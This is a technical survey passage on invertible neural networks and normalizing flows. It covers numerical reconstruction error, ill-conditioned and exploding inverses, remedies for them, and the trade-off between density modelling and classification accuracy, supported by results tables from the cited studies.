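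Jacobsen and colleagues found a mean relative error of 3 × 10⁻⁶ for the bijective i-RevNet on the ImageNet validation photographs. On 10,000 images of uniform noise, the mean was 5 × 10⁻⁶. Both are close to the precision of the arithmetic. If a single noise image had caused all of the error in that sample, its relative error would have been 5%, so no noise image can have had a larger one. *Decision Explanation and Feature Importance for Invertible Networks* (2019) gives a similar result for a 110-layer classifier on CIFAR-10, with a distance on the order of 10⁻⁶ between image and reconstruction.

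Recent flows that compute their inverse by iteration are less precise. *Accelerating Inference of Discrete Autoregressive Normalizing Flows by Selective Jacobi Decoding* (2025) speeds up decoding by updating many parts of the image in parallel and stopping early. It reports a mean squared error of 0.00636 on CIFAR-10, which it describes as near zero. The square root is 0.08, so the typical error is 8% of the brightness range if pixel values run from 0 to 1, or 4% if from −1 to 1. That may be fine for generating pictures, but it could hide a small change that altered a classifier's decision.

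### Why a small error can come from an ill-conditioned inverse

The Jacobian gives the change in the code that results from a small change in the image. Its singular values are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks changes along a set of perpendicular directions. The condition number is the largest singular value divided by the smallest. If it is large, the inverse is ill-conditioned, meaning some small changes in the code cause much larger changes in the image than others do.

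Jacobsen and colleagues computed the 150,528 singular values of the bijective i-RevNet for one photograph, which they describe as typical. The largest 1,000 held 80% of the energy (the sum of the squared singular values), and the largest 10,000 held 97%, leaving 3% for the other 140,528. The root-mean-square singular value of the top 1,000 was therefore about 60 times that of the smallest 140,528. Decoding reverses this ratio, so a code change of a given size alters the image roughly 60 times as much along a typical direction from the smallest 140,528 as along a typical one from the top 1,000.

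Additive couplings make some imbalance between the singular values almost unavoidable. The Jacobian determinant of these layers always has absolute value 1, and this equals the product of the singular values. A network that stretches some directions therefore has to shrink others.

An example with two pixel values shows how such a network can still reconstruct its input:

y₁ = x₁,  y₂ = x₂ + 100x₁

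The singular values are about 100 and 0.01, so the condition number is about 10,000. On the seven-digit computer, the input (0.5, 0.1234567) has the code (0.5, 50.12346). The inverse subtracts 50 and recovers 0.12346, with an error of 3 × 10⁻⁶. The error is small because the layer copies x₁ exactly, so both directions compute the same 50.

Suppose somebody changes y₁ in the code from 0.5 to 0.51 and leaves y₂ alone. The inverse then subtracts 51, and the second pixel becomes −0.87654. An edit of 0.01 has moved the pixel by 1, the whole range from black to white. The arithmetic is still accurate, so this is the correct image for the edited code. The low round-trip error did not reveal this sensitivity because rounding errors are thousands of times smaller than the edit.

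A better numerical check for edited codes is to decode the edited code, encode the resulting image and compare the new code with the edited one. Saving the image with 256 brightness levels changes each pixel by up to 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, far more than 32-bit rounding does, so the network might put the saved image in a different class. The check should therefore encode the saved image too.

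### Which layers fail, and on what data

Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks*, studied these failures systematically. If encoding adds an error δ to the code and decoding adds an error δ₂ to the image, the reconstruction error is at most

Lip(f⁻¹) · ‖δ‖ + ‖δ₂‖

Here Lip(f⁻¹) is the Lipschitz constant of the inverse. A map is bi-Lipschitz if both it and its inverse have a finite Lipschitz constant. Behrmann and colleagues call an inverse exploding when the singular values of its Jacobian can become arbitrarily large.

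The bound on how much a layer's inverse can stretch distances depends on the type of layer. For an additive coupling layer, the factor is at most 1 + L, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the network inside the layer. For an invertible residual block, it is at most 1/(1 − L), which is 2 for L = 0.5 and 10 for L = 0.9. An affine coupling layer has no finite bound that holds for all inputs. Its output contains the product x₂ · exp(s(x₁)), so the effect of a small change in x₁ grows without limit as x₂ grows, and the inverse contains a similar product. A bound exists only if the values stay within a fixed range.

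The bound for a deep network is the product of the bounds for its layers, so it usually far exceeds the actual error. Behrmann and colleagues therefore use the bounds to compare designs. This comparison suggests that affine couplings are most at risk on unfamiliar data. In a two-dimensional test, their affine models did become non-invertible outside the region containing the training points.

They then encoded and decoded 10,000 samples from each of several other sources with two density models already trained on CIFAR-10, Glow and Residual Flow (a 2019 model built from invertible residual blocks). The table gives absolute errors, and Glow's mean excludes images with infinite error.

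| Images | Glow, share with infinite error | Glow, mean error of the rest | Residual Flow, mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 0.00006 | 0.029 |
| House numbers | 0% | 0.00006 | 0.073 |
| Places | 24.9% | 0.099 | 0.029 |
| Textures | 37.0% | 0.078 | 0.020 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 38.9% | 0.16 | 0.035 |
| Uniform noise | 100% | none left | 0.017 |

On CIFAR-10, Glow's error is several hundred times smaller than Residual Flow's, so a test on that dataset alone would have favoured Glow. Residual Flow never produced an infinite error, and its larger errors may come from stopping the iterative inverse too early. In a separate test on photographs of faces, visible errors disappeared when Behrmann and colleagues let the iteration converge.

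Behrmann and colleagues also found failures within the training distribution. Their face models used 32 brightness levels with random noise of up to one level added, so every image within that noise range counted as equally likely. Starting from a training photograph, they took up to 200 gradient steps within this range to maximize the reconstruction error. Two affine models, one with scale factors restricted to between 0.5 and 1, returned invalid numbers for altered photographs that looked the same as the originals. The Residual Flow returned finite values, but they note that the comparison was not entirely fair because memory limits restricted that search to five iterations of the inverse.

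An affine model of faces also produced several pictures with invalid pixels when it decoded codes drawn at random from the normal distribution. Edited codes may cause the same problem, because they don't come from real images either.

Xu and Campbell (2023) suggest in *Embracing the chaos* that unstable flows can still be useful. They compared 64-bit calculations with 2,048-bit ones and confirmed that errors grew exponentially with the number of layers, but the flows' samples and densities were often still accurate. They think this is because a calculation with rounding errors often stays close to an exact calculation that started from a slightly different point. This helps with averages over many samples, but is less reassuring for someone who wants the image for one particular code, because the computed image may belong to a different code.

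### Failures in classifiers

Training a normalizing flow gives some protection against an exploding inverse. The log-determinant in its objective is the sum of the logarithms of the singular values, so the objective heavily penalizes singular values close to zero. A classification loss has no such term, and it can even reward a network for shrinking the differences between images of the same class, which produces small singular values.

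Behrmann and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 with 48 coupling blocks in a design similar to Glow. They compared additive with affine couplings, and a fixed shuffle with a learned 1 × 1 convolution for mixing the channels between blocks. They trained each network without a penalty and with each of two penalties. The flow penalty adds the normalizing-flow objective with a small weight. The finite-difference penalty discourages large stretches in both the network and its inverse, measured by moving the input a small distance in a random direction and checking how far the output moves.

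| Network | Accuracy and error, no penalty | With finite-difference penalty | With flow penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, shuffle | 88.4%, 0.0001 | 88.5%, 0.00005 | 88.5%, 0.00002 |
| Additive, convolution | 89.7%, 0.04 | 89.7%, 0.001 | 89.5%, 0.001 |
| Affine, shuffle | 87.6%, invalid | 88.1%, 0.00003 | 88.3%, 0.00003 |
| Affine, convolution | 89.1%, infinite | 89.5%, 0.001 | 89.7%, 0.001 |

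Without a penalty, both affine networks stopped being numerically invertible but still classified about as well as the others, so this failure can't be detected from accuracy. The affine network with convolutions had a smallest singular value of 1.9 × 10⁻¹², which means its inverse could magnify an error about 500 billion times. Both additive networks remained invertible, but the one with learned convolutions had almost 400 times the error of the one with a shuffle.

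The failure does show up when training relies on the inverse to save memory. In the affine network with convolutions, gradients computed from reconstructed features diverged from the true ones early in training and later became invalid. Hascoet and colleagues observed a milder form in networks that invert every normalization and activation layer. Accuracy fell as these networks were made deeper, but it kept improving with depth when the same networks were trained with stored features.

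### Remedies and their cost

At the weights in the table, both penalties restored the inverse and lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. The affine networks improved by 0.4 to 0.7 points. Differences this small may be due to chance. A flow penalty 100 times stronger reduced the accuracy of the affine network with convolutions to 83.3%. It halved the reconstruction error but made the inverse worse conditioned, raising the condition number from about 2,200 to 10,000.

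The flow penalty takes almost no extra computation with coupling layers. The finite-difference penalty tripled the training time when Behrmann and colleagues applied it at every step. Applying it at every tenth step stabilised the network about as well and added only 26% to the training time. But both penalties act near the training images, so neither guarantees a stable inverse for other images or for edited codes.

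Changing the layers gives broader protection. Hascoet and colleagues kept the scale factors in batch normalization away from zero. Behrmann and colleagues restricted the scale of affine couplings to between 0.5 and 1. This prevented visible failures on random codes from a CIFAR-10 model without worsening bits per dimension. But if 20 layers halve the same value, their inverse magnifies an error in it about a million times, as much as the three layers in the opening example. Additive couplings and invertible residual blocks allow a bound on this magnification for all inputs, provided that training limits the Lipschitz constants of the networks inside them.

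Orthogonal layers avoid the problem for linear steps because their singular values are all 1, so they preserve lengths. Etmann, Ke and Schönlieb (2020), in *iUNets*, use learned orthogonal convolutions to shrink and enlarge the grid in networks for medical images. They also found that normalising features over groups of channels or whole layers stabilised the inverse in practice. *Robustly Invertible Nonlinear Dynamics and the BiLipREN* (2025) presents models with bounds in both directions, but for signals that change over time, not image classification.

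A third option is more precise arithmetic. With 64 bits, a computer keeps about 16 digits, and inverting the three layers that scale by 0.01 would increase an error of 10⁻¹⁶ to only 10⁻¹⁰. *Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models* uses 64 bits only for the additions and subtractions that the inverse has to undo. *Normalizing Flow Maps* (2026) reports that a flow with an exact inverse in theory lost that inverse in practice. Adding noise to the training images and gradually reducing it to zero made it possible to recover the inverse in 64-bit arithmetic. For additive couplings, fixed-point numbers can make the inverse exact if the computer stores the digits that it would otherwise drop. None of these methods makes the decoded image less sensitive to edits, since the singular values stay the same.

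Training a network to be invertible gives a less accurate inverse than building the inverse into its layers. In *FALCON* (2025), training with a penalty on round-trip error left errors of about 10⁻². A second network, trained to compute the inverse, reduced them to about 10⁻⁴.

### The untrained network as a control

A network can pass all these checks without having learned anything. A coupling layer has an exact inverse whatever function it contains, including one with random weights. An i-RevNet should therefore reconstruct photographs even before training, when its classification accuracy is near chance. Running the round trip on the untrained network gives a baseline error, and a similar error after training does not show that the features are useful.

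Experiments with ordinary networks support this caution. In *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation*, He, Wang and Hopcroft (2016) searched for images that matched the features of VGG, a standard image classifier, and of a copy with random weights, using no prior that favoured natural images. The random network gave better reconstructions. Images reconstructed from its last pooling layer were still recognisable, while those from the trained network rarely showed even the outlines. They had selected some of the random weights for good reconstruction, but purely random weights also gave smaller errors than trained ones.

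*Randomness in Deconvolutional Networks for Visual Representation* (2017) also found that a trained decoder reconstructed images better from VGG's features when VGG's weights were random than when they were trained, and the gap widened in deeper layers. For AlexNet, random and trained weights gave very similar reconstructions. The paper attributes the gap in VGG to training, which makes the deeper layers discard details that classification doesn't need. In these networks, worse reconstruction went together with better classification.

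## Why sensible images and accurate predictions can conflict

An invertible network can recover a real image from its code, apart from rounding errors, so training for accuracy can't damage these reconstructions as it did VGG's. The conflict arises with codes that weren't computed from real images, such as edited codes, random codes, and codes between those of two photographs. A network trained only to classify may decode these to noise. Training it only to model images instead may make it classify badly.

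In *Training Normalizing Flows with the Information Bottleneck for Competitive Generative Classification*, Ardizzone, Rother and colleagues (2020) measured how much the two goals can conflict by training the same coupling network on CIFAR-10 with different objectives. The network reached 4.80 bits per dimension with a pure density objective. When trained only to classify, it misclassified 8.72% of the test images, but its density score rose to 17.27 bits per dimension, more than twice the 8 bits of a model that gives every brightness level equal probability.

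They also trained the network as a generative classifier, which learns how likely an image is under each class and picks the class by Bayes' rule. Trained with the standard likelihood objective, it reached 4.81 bits per dimension but misclassified 61.75% of the images.

### What the architecture costs

An invertible network must keep the number of values constant and can't use lossy pooling. To see how these constraints affect accuracy, Ardizzone and colleagues trained their network as an ordinary classifier and compared it with a ResNet that had a residual block in place of each coupling block, with the same number of parameters and the same training settings. The invertible network misclassified 9.22% of the CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 6.51% for the ResNet.

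The size of this gap depends on the design. On the same dataset, the invertible residual network of Behrmann and colleagues came within 0.1 points of the same network without the constraint that makes it invertible. Invertibility also doesn't seem to prevent a network from fitting its training data. Jacobsen and colleagues found that the training loss of the bijective i-RevNet on ImageNet fell much as a ResNet's did.

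The architecture also restricts which images the codes can decode to. The decoder is continuous, so it maps a connected region of codes to a connected region of pixel arrays. Codes drawn from a normal distribution form one connected region, but images of frogs and images of trucks may form two separate ones. Some codes must then decode to pixel arrays that lie between those regions and are not real images.

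A one-dimensional example shows how many codes must decode to values outside the data. Suppose the codes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the data lie between 0 and 1 or between 2 and 3. To reach both pieces, a continuous inverse must also cross the gap from 1 to 2. If it can stretch distances by a factor of at most 100, it needs at least 0.01 units of code to cross this gap of length 1. At least 1% of the codes therefore decode to values that never occur in the data, and this share can approach zero only if the stretch factor grows without limit.

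*Relaxing Bijectivity Constraints with Continuously Indexed Normalising Flows* (2019) proves that if the regions covered by the codes and by the data differ in their number of pieces or holes, a flow's bi-Lipschitz constant must grow without limit as the fit approaches perfection. *On the expressivity of bi-Lipschitz normalizing flows* (2021) bounds the mismatch that remains when the constant is limited. The bounded layers that prevent an exploding inverse therefore also restrict how well a flow can fit separate groups of images.

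The difference between 4.80 and 17.27 bits per dimension comes from the training objective. These limits can't explain it, because Ardizzone and colleagues obtained both numbers with the same architecture.

### What cross-entropy leaves free

Classifiers are usually trained with cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. This loss depends on the latent code only through the class scores. Suppose the classifier head uses only a few latent values, z_s, and not the rest, z_n. Then any invertible change to z_n leaves every prediction and the loss unchanged.

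For example, dividing one of the ignored values by 1,000 doesn't affect accuracy but makes the decoded image 1,000 times as sensitive to edits of that value. More complicated changes could bend the ignored coordinates so that a straight line between two codes passes through codes unlike those of any real image. Cross-entropy doesn't penalize either change, but both affect a density objective.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) tested what the ignored values contain in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. They built an invertible network similar to i-RevNet but without the final linear map, so some of the latent values are the class scores. Its top-1 error on ImageNet was 29.5%, compared with 30.4% for ResNet-18 and 24.7% for ResNet-50.

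They took z_s from one image and z_n from another, and decoded the combination:

x* = f⁻¹(z_s from image A, z_n from image B)

Because f is bijective, encoding x* gives exactly the class scores of image A. But x* looked like image B on both MNIST and ImageNet. An image could therefore be given almost any content without changing any of its class scores, of which there are 10 for MNIST and 1,000 for ImageNet. The ImageNet results mostly looked natural, with occasional coloured artefacts. So after cross-entropy training, unfamiliar codes don't always decode to noise. Here they decode to sensible images for which the network's predictions are wrong.

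The network is accurate on ordinary test images because z_s and z_n agree there. Jacobsen and colleagues trained a second classifier on z_n alone, the values the network ignores when it classifies. This classifier misclassified 0.34% of the MNIST test digits, slightly fewer than the 0.39% that the network misclassified using z_s. The ignored values therefore also contained the information needed to identify nearly all the digits.

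A simpler example from the same work shows how a classifier can have such a failure and still get a perfect test score. The task is to tell whether a point in 100 dimensions lies on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 10. One classifier computes the distance from the centre using only the first 99 coordinates and compares it with 5.5. On the larger sphere, a typical coordinate has a size of about 1, so leaving one out reduces the computed distance only from 10 to about 9.95. Jacobsen and colleagues confirmed that this classifier can reach perfect accuracy. Yet changing only the last coordinate can move a point from the small sphere to the large one without changing the prediction.

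Ordinary networks have the same weakness. The researchers used gradient descent to adjust images until a trained ResNet-152 gave them approximately the same 1,000 scores as a different image, so the content and the scores could disagree here too. This is easier to demonstrate with the invertible network, because one inverse pass gives an exact result, while gradient descent takes thousands of steps.

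One could object that a swapped code combines values that never occur together in real images, so a classifier has had no chance to learn about it. Jacobsen and colleagues acknowledge that swapped images would follow the true data distribution only if z_s and z_n were independent, so they also tested less artificial changes to the images.

### A loss that removes the second copy

Jacobsen and colleagues describe the problem with mutual information, the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. An invertible network loses no information, so everything an image x reveals about its label y must be somewhere in the code:

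I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n | z_s)

The last term is the information z_n adds about the label once z_s is known. For ten equally common digits, the label contains 3.3 bits. Once z_s provides all 3.3, the last term is zero and training with cross-entropy has nothing left to improve. But z_n on its own may still contain the same 3.3 bits.

Their alternative, the independence cross-entropy, adds a second classifier q that tries to predict the label from z_n. For an image with label y, the loss is

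−log p(y | z_s) + log q(y | z_n)

Training adjusts q to maximise the loss, which makes q a good classifier, while adjusting the invertible network to minimise it. Minimising the loss improves the predictions from z_s and removes information about the label from z_n. A likelihood term for z_n stabilises training and helps make the two parts of the code independent.

On MNIST, the new loss left the test error almost unchanged, at 0.38% instead of 0.39%. The error of a classifier trained on z_n rose from 0.34% to 27.7%. Swapping z_n between two digits now changed their style but not their identity. z_n still held some information about identity, because the classifier trained on it was right 72% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing.

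They then trained on digits with an added clue to the class and tested without that clue. In one version, the clue was a single extra pixel whose position revealed the class, and the test images didn't have it. In the other, each class had its own type of background texture during training, but the test images paired textures and digits at random. The table gives the test errors.

| Network and loss | Extra pixel | Background texture |
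|---|---|---|
| ResNet, cross-entropy | 73.8% | 87.8% |
| Invertible network, cross-entropy | 57.1% | 73.7% |
| Invertible network, independence cross-entropy | 34.7% | 60.0% |

The improvement of up to 38 points that the paper highlights compares the new loss with the ResNet, so it includes a change of architecture. Within the invertible network, the new loss reduced the error by 22 points with the extra pixel and by 14 points with the textures, but the network still misclassified a third of the digits in the easier test. The paper also proves that the scores keep all the information about the label after such a change, but the proof assumes that z_n reveals nothing about the label during training. That assumption does not hold when a z_n classifier is right 72% of the time.

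Training classifiers to withstand small changes to an image is common, but it doesn't solve the problem. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that classifiers trained this way were more vulnerable than undefended ones to changes that alter the true class but not the prediction.

### Why likelihood training neglects the label

Density training constrains the whole code, but using the label does little to lower the loss of a generative classifier trained this way. At 4.8 bits per dimension, encoding a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values takes about 14,700 bits. Encoding its label, which has ten possible values, takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, or 0.02% of the total. Improving the image model by 0.001 bits per dimension shortens the encoding by 3.1 bits, almost as much as knowing the label perfectly.

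Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, derive this from the objective. The cost of an image together with its label splits into two parts:

−log p(x, y) = −log p(x) − log p(y | x)

A model that ignores the classes and gives each one a probability of 1/10 has a loss of 3.3 bits on the label. If it confidently predicts the wrong class and gives the correct one a probability of only 0.001, the loss is 10 bits. A model that can't yet tell the classes apart reliably therefore has a lower loss if it gives them similar probabilities, and small improvements in predicting pixels reduce its total loss far more than predicting the label better would.

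Fetaya and colleagues tested this with three versions of Glow. The first gives each class its own Gaussian in latent space. The second adds a classification term that makes the label count 3,072 times as much on CIFAR-10. The third also reserves a small part of the latent code for the class scores.

| Training | MNIST accuracy, bits per dimension | CIFAR-10 accuracy, bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
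| Likelihood only | 96.9%, 0.95 | 56.8%, 3.47 |
| With classification term | 99.0%, 1.10 | 83.2%, 3.54 |
| With part of the code reserved | 99.3%, 1.00 | 84.0%, 3.53 |

On CIFAR-10, the classification term raised accuracy by 26 points but worsened the density by 0.07 bits per dimension, or about 215 bits per image, which is 65 times the information in the label. Reserving part of the code gave better accuracy and better density than the classification term alone, so at least some of the loss in density was avoidable.

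The same pattern appears without an invertible architecture. PixelCNN++ predicts an image pixel by pixel and has no latent code to invert. When Fetaya and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-10 by likelihood alone, it reached only 25.5% accuracy at 3.05 bits per dimension. Adding a heavily weighted classification term raised accuracy to 85.8%, but also raised bits per dimension to 3.34.

The problem is smaller on MNIST because knowing the digit makes most pixels predictable, whereas knowing that a photograph shows a cat leaves the cat's pose, its position and the background uncertain. To test this explanation, Fetaya and colleagues replaced the black background of the digits with greyscale CIFAR-10 images. With the classification term, the network still classified 98% of the digits correctly, but its density score rose from 1.10 to 4.58 bits per dimension. Blurring the backgrounds made the images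 easier to model, and the strongest blur lowered the score to 1.67.

A model can classify an image confidently even when the image's log-likelihood differs little between classes. The correct class has a probability of 99.999% if the image's log-likelihood is about 20 bits higher under that class than under each of the other nine. Spread over 3,072 values, this is 0.0065 bits per dimension. Fetaya and colleagues found that log-likelihood varies much more from one test image to another, so an image with the wrong label doesn't have an unusual log-likelihood.

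Ardizzone and colleagues explain that the standard likelihood objective pulls each code towards the centre of its own class's Gaussian, but has no term that pushes it away from the other centres. The centres can therefore drift towards one another, and the network then models images in general while hardly distinguishing the classes. Fixing the centres at separate positions reduced the error from 61.75% to 40.04%, still far above the 8.72% from training for classification alone.

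### Separating the classes

A classification term pushes the classes apart, which can leave the space between them nearly empty. Suppose two equally common classes have latent codes that follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and means d apart. The best classifier picks the class with the nearer mean. It makes a mistake when a code lies more than d/2 from its own mean in the direction of the other, so its error is Φ(−d/2), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t.

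The density midway between the means, divided by the density at either mean, is

2 exp(−d²/8) / (1 + exp(−d²/2))

| Distance between means | Classification error | Density midway, relative to a class centre |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.9% | 1.07 |
| 4 | 2.3% | 0.27 |
| 6 | 0.13% | 0.022 |

At a distance of 2, the distributions overlap so much that the midpoint is slightly denser than either centre. At a distance of 6, the classifier is almost always right, but the midpoint is only a fiftieth as dense as either centre. Increasing the distance to 8 would prevent another 13 errors per 10,000 predictions but make the midpoint 33 times less dense.

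Such increases keep lowering the cross-entropy loss. Ardizzone and colleagues found that the class centres kept drifting apart until training became unstable. They prevented this with label smoothing, which sets the target probability for the correct class slightly below 100%.

The example is only an illustration, and its relevance to images depends on the assumption that codes in denser regions of the latent space decode to better images. This is plausible because most training images have codes in those regions, so training shapes the inverse mainly there.

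But an image can have a high likelihood under the model without looking sensible. Fetaya and colleagues blended pairs of real images from different classes pixel by pixel, which produces pictures of two overlapping objects. For 1,179 CIFAR-10 pairs, the blends were on average slightly more likely under the model than the real images. Every blend passed a likelihood threshold that only 78.6% of real test images passed. On MNIST, the blends were much less likely than the real images, and only 0.5% of the pairs had every blend pass the threshold. These likelihoods are densities in image space, which also include the determinant, so the results don't directly test the assumption about latent density.

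Ardizzone and colleagues provide more direct evidence. As they gave classification more weight, the class clusters moved apart, and images decoded from points between two test images became steadily worse. Similar classes, such as cars and trucks, stayed connected. But raising the weight on classification also lowers the relative weight on modelling the images, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the decline comes from the empty space between classes.

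An empty region between classes can be correct. If no real images lie halfway between a frog and a truck, a good density model should assign low density there. Separating the classes makes it harder to follow a path from one to another, but codes within a class could still decode to good images.

### Whether the conflict is necessary

Fetaya and colleagues conclude that density modelling and robust classification "may fundamentally be at odds". Others attribute the conflict to poor training objectives and to networks that lack the capacity to represent everything both tasks require.

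Probability theory supports the second view in one respect. A model that matched the true distribution of images and labels exactly would have the best possible likelihood, and applying Bayes' rule to it would give the most accurate possible classifier, so there would be no trade-off between likelihood and accuracy.

Real models are too far from this point for the argument to help much. When a model's total loss is within 0.1 bits per image of the minimum, its class probabilities are also off by at most 0.1 bits on average. On CIFAR-10, this requires coming within 0.00003 bits per dimension of the best possible density. MintNet's improvement over the previous best figure was about 900 times larger than that margin. A near-perfect fit also doesn't protect against deliberate attacks. Fetaya and colleagues constructed distributions for which a model can be arbitrarily close to the truth and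 still make confident mistakes on more than a third of inputs when each is changed slightly.

*Generative or Discriminative?* (2025), which studies text classifiers, offers an explanation based on model capacity. It treats modelling the inputs and predicting the labels as related tasks. A large enough model can do both well, but a small one can improve at one only by getting worse at the other. If limited capacity is the whole explanation, the conflict should shrink as networks grow.

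The evidence on whether larger generative classifiers perform better is mixed. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) reports that they did significantly better on satellite images and online comments. But on microscope images of tissue from hospitals outside the training data, a smaller model did better than one 5.5 times its size. The paper attributes this to overfitting on limited data.

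Stronger evidence shows that the training objective matters. In *Flowing Backwards*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained TarFlow, the transformer-based flow, on ImageNet images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, with an added loss that makes some of its internal features similar to those of a pretrained image encoder. Accuracy rose from 40.0% to 57.0%. Image quality also improved, with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares statistics of generated and real images, falling from 11.76 to 11.25 (lower is better).

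An invertible network can therefore improve in both its images and its predictions without a change in design. But the added loss brings in knowledge from the encoder's training, so the result doesn't show that a flow could have learned the same features from likelihood alone. The 57% accuracy is also well below that of the ImageNet classifiers described earlier, although those worked with larger images.

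The TarFlow experiments also show signs of a remaining conflict. Applying the added loss to the two blocks nearest the image gave 61.6% accuracy and an FID of 12.73. Applying it in the same way to the two blocks nearest the latent code gave 55.1% and 12.12, so the better classifier produced worse images. Both versions still beat the original TarFlow, which reached 37.4% and 12.91 after equally long training. In a version for 256 × 256 images without the added loss, training for 1 million steps instead of 400,000 improved the FID from 13.82 to 13.05 but lowered accuracy from 46.0% to 40.2%.

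Changing the training objective has also helped a model that isn't invertible. In *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, Chen, Inouye and Gao (2025) fine-tuned a network that predicts images from coarse to fine. They trained it to make each image more likely under its own class and less likely under a wrong one, which improved its accuracy as a classifier. They wanted to benefit image generation too, so they chose this method over adding a classification term, which improves accuracy at the expense of generation.

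Some changes to the objective have not helped. Fetaya and colleagues replaced the Gaussians with distributions that tolerate outliers better, but saw no significant difference. They also tried adding an adversarial loss, in which a second network learns to distinguish generated images from real ones, but found the combination very hard to train.

Researchers could distinguish the two views by training one invertible design at several sizes, each with a range of weights on classification. For each size, they would record the best accuracy, the best image quality and how far a single network falls short of achieving both. If limited capacity is the cause, this shortfall should shrink towards zero as size increases. If it levels off above zero, either the conflict is more fundamental or the objective is still at fault, and repeating the test with a better objective could separate those explanations.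 Researchers would also have to vary the amount of training data, because overfitting can make a larger network classify worse even when capacity isn't the problem.

The result would be easier to interpret if researchers used artificial images generated from a known distribution. They could then calculate the lowest possible classification error and bits per dimension, and measure how far each network is from both limits. This isn't possible with photographs because their true distribution is unknown.

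## Choosing the balance in training, and what it costs in accuracy

A loss with an adjustable weight can produce invertible networks between the extremes of training only for density and training only for classification. Ardizzone and colleagues derived such a loss from the information bottleneck principle. Their network trained with this loss misclassified 10.27% of the CIFAR-10 test images at 5.25 bits per dimension. When they trained it only to classify, it misclassified 8.72% at 17.27 bits per dimension.

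### One Gaussian per class

In this design, the latent space contains one Gaussian for each class. All the Gaussians have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Each has its own centre μ_y, which training adjusts together with the network's weights. For K equally common classes, the density of a code is the average over the classes:

q(z) = (1/K) Σ_k N(z; μ_k, 1)

Bayes' rule then gives the probability of class y:

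q(y | z) = exp(−‖z − μ_y‖²/2) / Σ_k exp(−‖z − μ_k‖²/2)

The most probable class is the one with the nearest centre. Suppose two classes have their centres at 0 and 4 on a line, and an image of the first class has the code 1. The squared distances, divided by two, are 0.5 and 4.5, so the first class has a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or 98.2%.

The Jacobian determinant doesn't appear in this formula because it multiplies the density of every class by the same factor. The term ‖z‖² also cancels because it appears in every squared distance. This leaves a score of z·μ_y − ‖μ_y‖²/2 for each class, which is linear in the code. The head is therefore a linear classifier followed by a softmax, as in an ordinary network, and the boundary between any two classes is flat.

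### From the information bottleneck to a loss

For an image X with label Y and code Z, the quantity to minimise under the information bottleneck principle is

I(X; Z) − β I(Y; Z)

where β sets how much the label counts. In an invertible network, I(X; Z) is infinite. The code determines each brightness value exactly, to infinitely many digits, and every decimal digit adds 3.3 bits.

Ardizzone and colleagues make the objective finite by adding a little random noise to each training image. The noise is Gaussian with a small standard deviation σ, and it hides all digits of the brightness values that are much smaller than σ. The network changes the volume of the noise cloud around an image by the factor |det J_f(x)|. For small σ, the information then becomes approximately

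E[−log q(z)] − E[log |det J_f(x)|] − D log(σ√(2πe))

where E is the average over images and noise, and D is the number of pixel values. The last term grows without limit as σ shrinks, which is why the objective needs some noise. For a CIFAR-10 image and σ = 0.001 it amounts to about 24,300 bits. It doesn't depend on the network's weights, so training can ignore it. The other two terms are the negative log-density from the change-of-variables formula, computed for the noisy image.

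Training can't remove information from the code, despite the name "bottleneck", because the network is invertible. The true mutual information between an image and its noisy code depends only on the data and σ. The expression above is an upper bound on it, because it uses the model's density in place of the true one. Ardizzone and colleagues prove that the bound exceeds the true value by exactly the amount by which the model misfits the images, so lowering the bound means modelling the images better. The noise doesn't affect decoding, because the trained network remains invertible.

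For the label, I(Y; Z) is at least H(Y) + E[log q(y | z)], where H(Y) is the entropy of the labels and doesn't depend on the network. Maximising this lower bound is the same as minimising the cross-entropy. The complete loss for one image is

−log q(z) − log |det J_f(x)| − β log q(y | z)

The first two terms form the image term, which fits the codes to the mixture of Gaussians without using the label. The last term, the class term, pulls each code towards the centre of its own class and away from the other centres.

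Plain class-conditional likelihood is the case β = 1, and it lacks this push. Since q(y | z) = q(z | y)/(K q(z)), the two occurrences of q(z) cancel, and apart from a constant the loss becomes −log q(z | y) − log |det J_f(x)|. This loss depends on the class centres only through the distance from z to the correct one. If the other centre in the example moves from 4 to 0, the two classes become indistinguishable and the class term rises from 0.018 to 0.69, but the plain class-conditional likelihood of the image stays the same.

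β therefore has to be far above 1. Ardizzone and colleagues divide the image term by D and call the resulting weight γ = β/D. On CIFAR-10, γ = 1 means β = 3,072, while plain class-conditional likelihood corresponds to γ = 0.0003.

They also trained 25 networks with noise levels σ between 0.0001 and 1 to check how much noise the method needs. The losses and accuracy did not depend on σ when it was below about a quarter of the step between brightness levels. They used σ = 0.001, which is close to that limit.

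### Results on small photographs

The table gives their results for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. All rows except the last use the same invertible network.

| Training | CIFAR-10 error, bits per dimension | CIFAR-100 error, bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Image term only | no classifier, 4.80 | no classifier, 4.82 |
| Plain class-conditional likelihood | 61.75%, 4.81 | 97.92%, 4.82 |
| The same with fixed centres | 40.04%, 4.83 | 69.28%, 5.07 |
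| Both terms | 10.27%, 5.25 (γ = 1) | 42.57%, 4.94 (γ = 0.1) |
| Class term only | 8.72%, 17.27 | 33.78%, 18.44 |
| Ordinary linear classifier as head | 9.22%, not reported | 37.54%, not reported |
| ResNet | 6.51%, none | 29.27%, none |

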